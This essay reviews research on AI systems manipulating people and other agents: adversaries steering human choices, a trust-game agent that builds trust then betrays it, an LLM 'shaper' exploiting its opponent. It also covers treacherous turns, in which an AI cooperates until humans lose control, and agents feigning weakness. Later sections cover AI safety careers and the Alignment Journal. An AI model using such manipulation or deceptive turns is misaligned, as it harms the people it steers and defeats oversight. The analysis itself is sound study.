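In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary decided in advance which choices would be rewarded, and its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply reward the target more often. The 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50 per cent. The adversary achieved this largely by placing rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it and using up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to notice them.

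MacKinlay describes this tactic incorrectly in a footnote to his post, where he says the AI sometimes gave up a high reward for itself to hide the manipulation. The burned rewards were the participants', and the rules required the AI to place them somewhere. It gave up nothing, so the tactic is not evidence of an AI making a sacrifice to conceal its aims.

In another task, people had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and the average number of errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials. The effect is small, but this adversary could not see how each person was responding.

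The third game was a ten-round trust game. In each round a person received 20 units and could invest any number of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version, trained to maximise its own earnings, began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalise earnings, repaid more and drew larger investments as the game went on. If a person invested 10 units, this version received 30 and returned about 10, so both ended the round with about 20.

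These experiments are good evidence that an AI system can learn to steer people by modelling their behaviour, and that its objective determines whether they benefit. They are much weaker evidence about people dealing with a powerful AI in ordinary life. The tasks were very simple, the sums of money were small, and the adversary controlled all the feedback. Outside the laboratory, people can ask for advice, compare experiences or refuse to continue. Some also punish an unfair partner even when they lose out themselves, which the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests could deter extortion.

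MacKinlay acknowledges that he knows of no test of opponent-shaping methods on people, but argues that they should be at least as effective as the "naïve algorithm" in this experiment. That does not follow, because the experiment's adversary trained against a detailed model of how people's choices change with experience, while Advantage Alignment assumes a much simpler opponent. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a textbook learning algorithm and tried it on their artificial person. It produced the target choice 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for the adversary trained on human data. An accurate model of the person therefore seems to matter more than a general theory of learners.

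This supports another of MacKinlay's ideas, that inequality between agents depends partly on how well one can model the other. He proposes varying the accuracy of this modelling, along with β, to study manipulation in controlled experiments. He describes β as how much an agent cares about influencing its opponent, but in the derivation it measures how strongly the *opponent* responds to expected rewards. A programmer can still adjust β, but a large value may mean that the agent has misjudged its opponent.

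Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) later extended the evidence to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using two copies of a small model with about two billion parameters. When both learned independently, they ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then turned one copy into a "shaper". Its opponent updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward across all five. The shaper could therefore learn to sacrifice reward early to influence the opponent's later training.

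The shaper learned to exploit its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games. In games that rewarded coordination, it led both players to better results. This fits MacKinlay's expectation that a more sophisticated learner can either exploit or help a simpler one, depending on the incentives. The setting was narrow, though, because the agents chose between two moves by producing a single token, without first writing out any reasoning, and the opponent kept retraining on its games with the shaper.

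People may also be able to steer AI systems. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* compares people with language-model agents that gather information and make choices, as web agents do. Defaults, recommendations and highlighted options could dominate the models' decisions. Showing the models examples of more human-like behaviour made some of their responses less extreme but did little to remove this sensitivity. It seems an AI system can be very capable and still be easy to manipulate, so capability is only a rough guide to whether AI systems will influence people or people will influence them.

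### Treacherous turns and institutions

In a treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates during training and turns against people once it is deployed. MacKinlay suggests that opponent shaping can explain this as a single strategy, in which a patient, self-interested agent builds trust early and exploits it later. He leaves the conditions for such a turn to future work.

The selfish adversary in the trust game behaved much like this. It could profit from betrayal because it knew the game would end after ten rounds. Patience does not explain the betrayal, since a patient player facing tit-for-tat in the prison example does best to keep cooperating. To profit from betrayal, an AI system would similarly need a point after which people could no longer punish it, and deployment would be such a point only if people then lost control of the system.

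MacKinlay also worries about agents that misjudge each other's abilities. One that wrongly believes it is much stronger may try to exploit a near-equal and start a damaging conflict. An agent might also pretend to be weak to draw a rival into this mistake. He therefore thinks stability may require powerful agents to signal their strength credibly. This is a conjecture, and none of the experiments he cites tests it.

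Finally, he concludes that large populations of AI agents will need institutions such as laws, markets and social norms. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a many-player version of the Advantage Alignment formula, with a separate term for each of the other players. If every agent keeps its own model of every other agent, ten agents need 90 models and 1,000 agents need 999,000.

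MacKinlay writes that this growth "formally demonstrates" why pairwise reciprocity fails at scale. But earlier in the same post, he explains that agents can share models during training, which makes the resources needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents. His better argument is that learning reciprocity with everyone would require agents to have too much experience of one another.

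The prison example supports this argument. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation there only if the next meeting counts at least half as much as the current one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, two players must meet again within about six rounds. If 1,000 agents pair up at random in each round, any two of them meet about once in 999 rounds, so the threat of retaliation does almost nothing to deter cheating. A shared record of past behaviour could restore the threat, because an agent that cheated one partner would then face consequences from the next.

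## Careers and peer review in AI alignment

MacKinlay argues that large populations of AI agents will need institutions in order to cooperate. He has also worked on two of the alignment field's own institutions, the advice that draws people into the field and the review of their papers.

In 2025 MacKinlay posted *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. Organisations such as the career advice group 80,000 Hours encourage professionals to move into AI safety. MacKinlay asked whether this advice is good for the people who follow it and for the field. He later revised the post and changed the title to call the advice "likely miscalibrated".

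### Alice's decision

MacKinlay's example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about a tenth of her income. She has saved enough to spend six months applying for jobs at existing AI safety organisations. He measures everything in donation-equivalent dollars, so a job that does as much good in a year as a $100,000 donation has an impact of $100,000.

If Alice finds nothing, the six months cost her $25,000. If she succeeds, she loses $78,000 a year from a $60,000 pay cut and the $18,000 she used to donate. If the new job's impact is worth $100,000 a year, her net gain is $22,000 a year.

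The move breaks even when her chance of success per application is

p* = cδ / (λΔu).

Here c is the cost of a year without work ($50,000), Δu is the annual gain ($22,000), λ is the number of suitable openings a year and δ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of one third, a lasting gain of $22,000 a year is worth $66,000 today. A rate this high might suit someone who expects AI to change the world radically within a few years. With 24 openings a year, cδ/λ is about $690, which is MacKinlay's figure for the hurdle each application must clear. Dividing by $22,000 gives a break-even chance of about 3 per cent.

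At that rate, Alice has about a 32 per cent chance of getting at least one offer from 12 applications in six months. Advice to try can therefore be sound even if two-thirds of the people who follow it fail.

The formula leaves out the length of the career break because Alice's odds in the model are the same in her sixth month as in her first. But someone with the wrong skills for one job probably has the wrong skills for the next, so ten rejections should lower her estimate of her chances. MacKinlay acknowledges this and warns that his calculation is probably too optimistic. The bigger problem is that Alice doesn't know her chances to begin with, and career advisers rarely publish the data she would need.

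### When more applicants waste value

Alice counts the whole impact of the job as her own, but if she had not applied, the employer would probably have hired someone else. She adds only the difference between her impact and that person's. To estimate this difference, MacKinlay assumes a fixed number of jobs, employers who always pick the best people, and applicants who do not know how good they are. The answer then depends on how much the applicants differ in ability.

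Under an exponential distribution, the best applicants are better than the rest, but not enormously so. A successful applicant then adds, on average, the average impact of the whole pool, whatever its size. If that average is $50,000, Alice's success adds $50,000 but costs her $78,000, so the move is a bad one whatever her chance of success.

MacKinlay calculates the field's gains and losses differently, leaving out wages and counting only impact and donations. A failed six-month break costs the field about $9,000 in donations. With 24 jobs and an average impact of $50,000, one more applicant raises the field's total impact by about $5,000 a year if there are already 240 applicants, but by only $1,200 if there are 1,000. At the same discount rate, those gains are worth $15,000 and $3,600 today. The break-even point is about 400 applicants. Beyond that, each new applicant costs the field more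 in donations than it gains from a slightly better choice of staff.

A very large applicant pool may be worthwhile if a few people, whom MacKinlay calls "unicorns", have far more impact than everyone else. He models this case with the Fréchet distribution, whose shape parameter sets how extreme the best applicants are. If the parameter is 2, quadrupling the pool only halves the value of the next applicant, whereas in the exponential case it cuts that value to a quarter. Nobody has measured which distribution is closer to the truth.

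MacKinlay also argues that if unicorns exist, far too many people will apply, even if they are well informed. In one of his cases, the ideal number of applicants for the field is about 30,000, but more than 400,000 would apply. (In the revised post, the figures are 11,600 and 178,000.) He attributes the gap to the fact that one more application is worthwhile for Alice if its expected gain exceeds $690 a year, while an extra applicant is worthwhile for the field only if they add at least $18,000 a year.

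The $690 threshold is for a single application, whereas the $18,000 one is for a whole career break, which his appendix assumes is very long, so the two are not comparable. For a six-month break, the field's threshold is a little under $3,000, while Alice's is about $8,300 for her 12 applications. A failed break costs Alice $25,000 and the field $9,000, so if she values impact as highly as money, she should give up earlier than would be best for the field. With these numbers, the model predicts too few well-informed applicants. There would be too many only if people greatly overestimated their chances or their impact.

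They may well do so, and here MacKinlay's case is stronger. Advice organisations do not bear the consequences of failed career breaks, and they can easily maximise the number of applications. The original post concluded that the field may be oversubscribed. The revised one makes the more defensible claim that nobody has the feedback needed to tell. MacKinlay wants employers to publish how many people apply, get interviews and receive offers, and to tell rejected candidates roughly where they ranked. He wants advisers to check their forecasts against what happens to the people they advise.

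MacKinlay advises people considering a move into AI alignment to apply for a few jobs before resigning, and to stay in their current jobs if a major funder refuses them a career-transition grant. Open Philanthropy refused him one, and he moved into alignment anyway. However, his model covers only people who compete for existing jobs, and he made the move partly by helping to start a journal.

One commenter raised a problem with converting everything to dollars. They donated only to animal welfare but thought their skills better suited to AI safety, so moving into that field would take money from one cause and give labour to the other. MacKinlay replied that the conversion had let him avoid this question, and that it "smuggles in multiple subjective factors". He doubted that the two causes could be compared in general, though he thought people still had to weigh them when deciding how to spend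 limited time and money.

The exchange rate Alice uses between the two causes can decide whether applying is worthwhile. If she thinks a dollar for animals does twice as much good as a dollar for AI safety, her lost donations count as $36,000, and her annual gain falls from $22,000 to $4,000. The break-even chance per application rises from 3 to 17 per cent, and she would need nearly a 90 per cent chance of an offer over six months.

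### What the Alignment Journal is for

The Alignment Journal helps researchers at a later stage of their careers, when they have written a paper and need competent people to read it. MacKinlay's fellow managing editor, Jess Riedel, is a senior research scientist at NTT Research. LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, lists the journal's announcement among Edmund Lau's posts, so Lau probably co-wrote it. David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which evaluates research in economics and policy, appears to have co-written it too.

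In *An Alignment Journal: Features and policies*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Journal blog, the founders describe the gap left by existing venues for alignment research. Traditional journals are slow, and their editors and reviewers are often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences are faster, but their reviewers are rushed and tend to favour short-term gains in capability. Workshops filter papers poorly and do little for an academic career. On internet forums, a few popular posts get close scrutiny and most get very little. A long proof about when an agent would choose to modify itself, for example, might not improve any benchmark and might be too technical for most forum readers.

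They chose a journal over a conference mainly so they could publish all year round and recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields. Conferences often draw reviewers from the people who submit papers, which is convenient but limits the range of reviewers.

The Alignment Journal is initially focusing on foundational research, such as theories of agency, safety proofs and methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Under its scope, published in September 2026, a paper's main claim should still matter with any particular model, dataset or benchmark removed. A theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" can pass this test. Editors will reject most benchmark papers without review, along with evaluations of AI models that contain no theoretical or conceptual advance. They welcome negative results, including failed attempts at formalisation if the authors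 can explain the failure.

### Paying reviewers and publishing their views

Most academic reviewers work unpaid. The founders expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and their example schedule works as follows:

| Component | Payment |
|---|---|
| Base | $100 plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | Base doubled |
| Each week before the four-week deadline | $100 |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $300 |

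A reviewer earns $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early. An excellent review delivered two weeks early pays $1,200, or $1,500 with the abstract. Quality raises the pay more than speed does, since an excellent review of that paper adds $500 and a week saved adds $100.

The founders tried a simpler version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, where reviewing a paper cost about $850. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors' responses. The example schedule would not fix that, because its speed bonus depends only on when the review is first submitted. Conference deadlines may also explain the prompt reports, so the trial is weak evidence that payment works.

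The founders also warn that reviewers may argue about whether their work was excellent, editors may favour friends, and outsiders may suspect researchers of pocketing charitable money. Many government scientists and foreign students cannot accept payment. The journal would let them direct it to a charity, which the founders concede is a weaker incentive.

Reviewers are anonymous while they assess a paper, but their names become public by default if the journal accepts it. One of them also writes a "reviewer abstract", printed beside the authors' own, that describes the paper's contribution, its weaknesses and who should read it. Rif A. Saurous wrote one for ODYSSEY, on a paper modelling how general abilities emerge as AI models grow. He pointed out that nothing in the model actually learns and that it was unclear which parameter values were realistic, neither of which the authors' abstract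 mentions.

Authors who cannot accept the reviewer's wording may withdraw the paper, even after acceptance. This gives them some power to soften criticism, since editors won't want to lose a paper so late, though the founders saw little conflict at ODYSSEY. The founders acknowledge that attribution has another gap, because a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected stays anonymous.

### Language models in the review process

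Authors and reviewers may use language models freely but remain responsible for what they submit. The announcement on the Alignment Journal blog also proposes using the models to flag checkable errors, suggest reviewers, check reviewers' comments against the paper, and warn authors of likely objections. The founders are considering buying reports from specialised AI review services, the best-known of which charges $30 to $50 a paper. Reviewers would probably see the AI report only after posting their own, so that it would not anchor their judgement.

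A later post on the Alignment Journal blog, *Adaptation to AI*, considers larger changes. Reviewers could get private AI feedback on their drafts, as at the 2025 ICLR conference, and a protocol could make an AI system the neutral arbiter between authors and reviewers. Papers themselves may also change if language models do much of the writing and reading.

MacKinlay pointed to *Mirror*, a journal of AI interpretability in which language models do the research and write the papers, and asked whether anyone found it valuable. After the September announcement, he listed another post, "Should our journal publish AI-drafted manuscripts?" The early policy had seemed to permit such manuscripts, but the question was evidently still open.

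### Objections

One commenter argued that the central problems of alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy. Riedel replied that it could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field, and that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us". But he also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered. The September scope is a compromise that covers work connecting alignment with moral philosophy and decision theory, but its demand for precision would still exclude much of what the commenter had in mind.

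Others worried about selective reporting, in which researchers publish only their most striking experiments. A journal can reduce this by accepting studies based on their design, before the results are known. Riedel considered that a low priority because theoretical work is less exposed to the problem. MacKinlay said that the journal did not yet plan to support replications, which he thought mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. These replies are reasonable for theorems but weaker for the "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems" that the September scope also covers, since a researcher can try many prompts and report only the alarming or reassuring results.

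After the announcement, Riedel expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. That target looks very ambitious, since the example schedule gives reviewers four weeks for their first report alone. When a reader later asked about the lack of visible progress, MacKinlay blamed the slow and delicate work of recruiting a credible board. The founders had not wanted to announce policies that the board should decide. The papers shown as "under review" on the website were software tests.

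Another commenter thought the founders were writing for LessWrong readers and might put off other academics. Riedel answered that this was how they talked, and promised more conventional language. He was also wary of money from AI companies, because it would create at least the appearance of bias. The journal's first-year funding came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind support from NTT Research, Riedel's employer. Refusing company money does not remove the conflict of interest, because one senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind and one adviser works at OpenAI. The journal therefore needs firm rules on who handles papers from those companies.

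### The board and the state of the journal

The announcement promised that an editorial board would take over, and the board now has authority over scholarly matters. Since September 2026, the Alignment Journal's eight senior editors have controlled acceptance decisions, scope and the appointment of other editors. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Vanessa Kosoy of the alignment organisation CORAL, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford. They decide policy by consensus until the journal adopts a formal governance system. A senior editor usually appoints an action editor to run a paper's review, and the full board hears appeals.

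MacKinlay and Riedel still control operations and strategy. They expect to hand this work to permanent staff and eventually an editor-in-chief. Seven people advise on strategy but do not normally handle papers. These advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated the technique of training AI models on human feedback. An adviser may also agree to hear complaints against the editors.

In September the journal was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is unclear whether it did. As of early December 2026 it has a board and a review system, but there is no public sign that it has published a paper.
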